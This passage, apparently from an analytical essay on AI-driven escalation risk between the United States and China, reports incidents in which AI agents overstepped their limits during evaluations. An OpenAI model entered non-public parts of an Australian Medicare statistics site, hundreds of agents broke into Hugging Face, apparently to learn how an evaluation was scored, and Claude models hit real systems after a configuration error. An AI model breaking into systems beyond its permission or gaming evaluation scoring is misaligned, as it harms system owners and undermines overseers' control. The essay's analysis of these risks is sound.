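People may also deliberately mislead a rival's analysts. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A third country that wanted the United States and China to damage each other could forge evidence of a recursion. Leaders who had learned to distrust such evidence might dismiss a genuine report.

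The episode also offers some evidence about willingness to act. American forces were ready to board a Chinese vessel soon after reading that it carried nuclear components, so fear of Beijing's reaction didn't stop the preparations. But they were already fighting a war in the region, and boarding a ship is a far smaller step than attacking a data center in China. Every government also takes the danger of nuclear weapons seriously. Officials took decades to become that alert to it, and few yet regard automated AI research the same way.

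China's public reaction was mild. The analysts Feng interviewed for the state-run Global Times treated the near miss as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said the danger came from putting speed ahead of verification.

### Break-ins that no government ordered

During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

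Other AI agents attacked companies. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

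Suppose the agents had reached a Chinese developer instead of Hugging Face. The developer's engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from an American AI company, which could look very much like an overt cyberattack, one of the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. Investigators in Beijing might correctly trace the intrusion to OpenAI and still be wrong about who had ordered it. A denial from American officials would not settle the question, because they would deny involvement even if they were responsible.

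Wildeford and Delaney's objection about AI attackers with no evident operator applies directly if one company's agents can accidentally damage another country's project.

Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the panic over these break-ins drew attention away from the Chinese ship, where people were using the AI under direct supervision. He is right that the ship came closer to causing a clash between nuclear powers. But the two kinds of accident could reinforce each other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, a Chinese analyst under pressure to explain it quickly might well ask a chatbot who was responsible.

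The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create could let Washington tell Beijing that an intrusion was an accident. That would help only if Beijing believed the message and Washington learned of the accident in time. Australia, an American ally, did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months, whereas a Chinese agency that found hundreds of intruders in a training cluster would probably decide within days what they were doing there.
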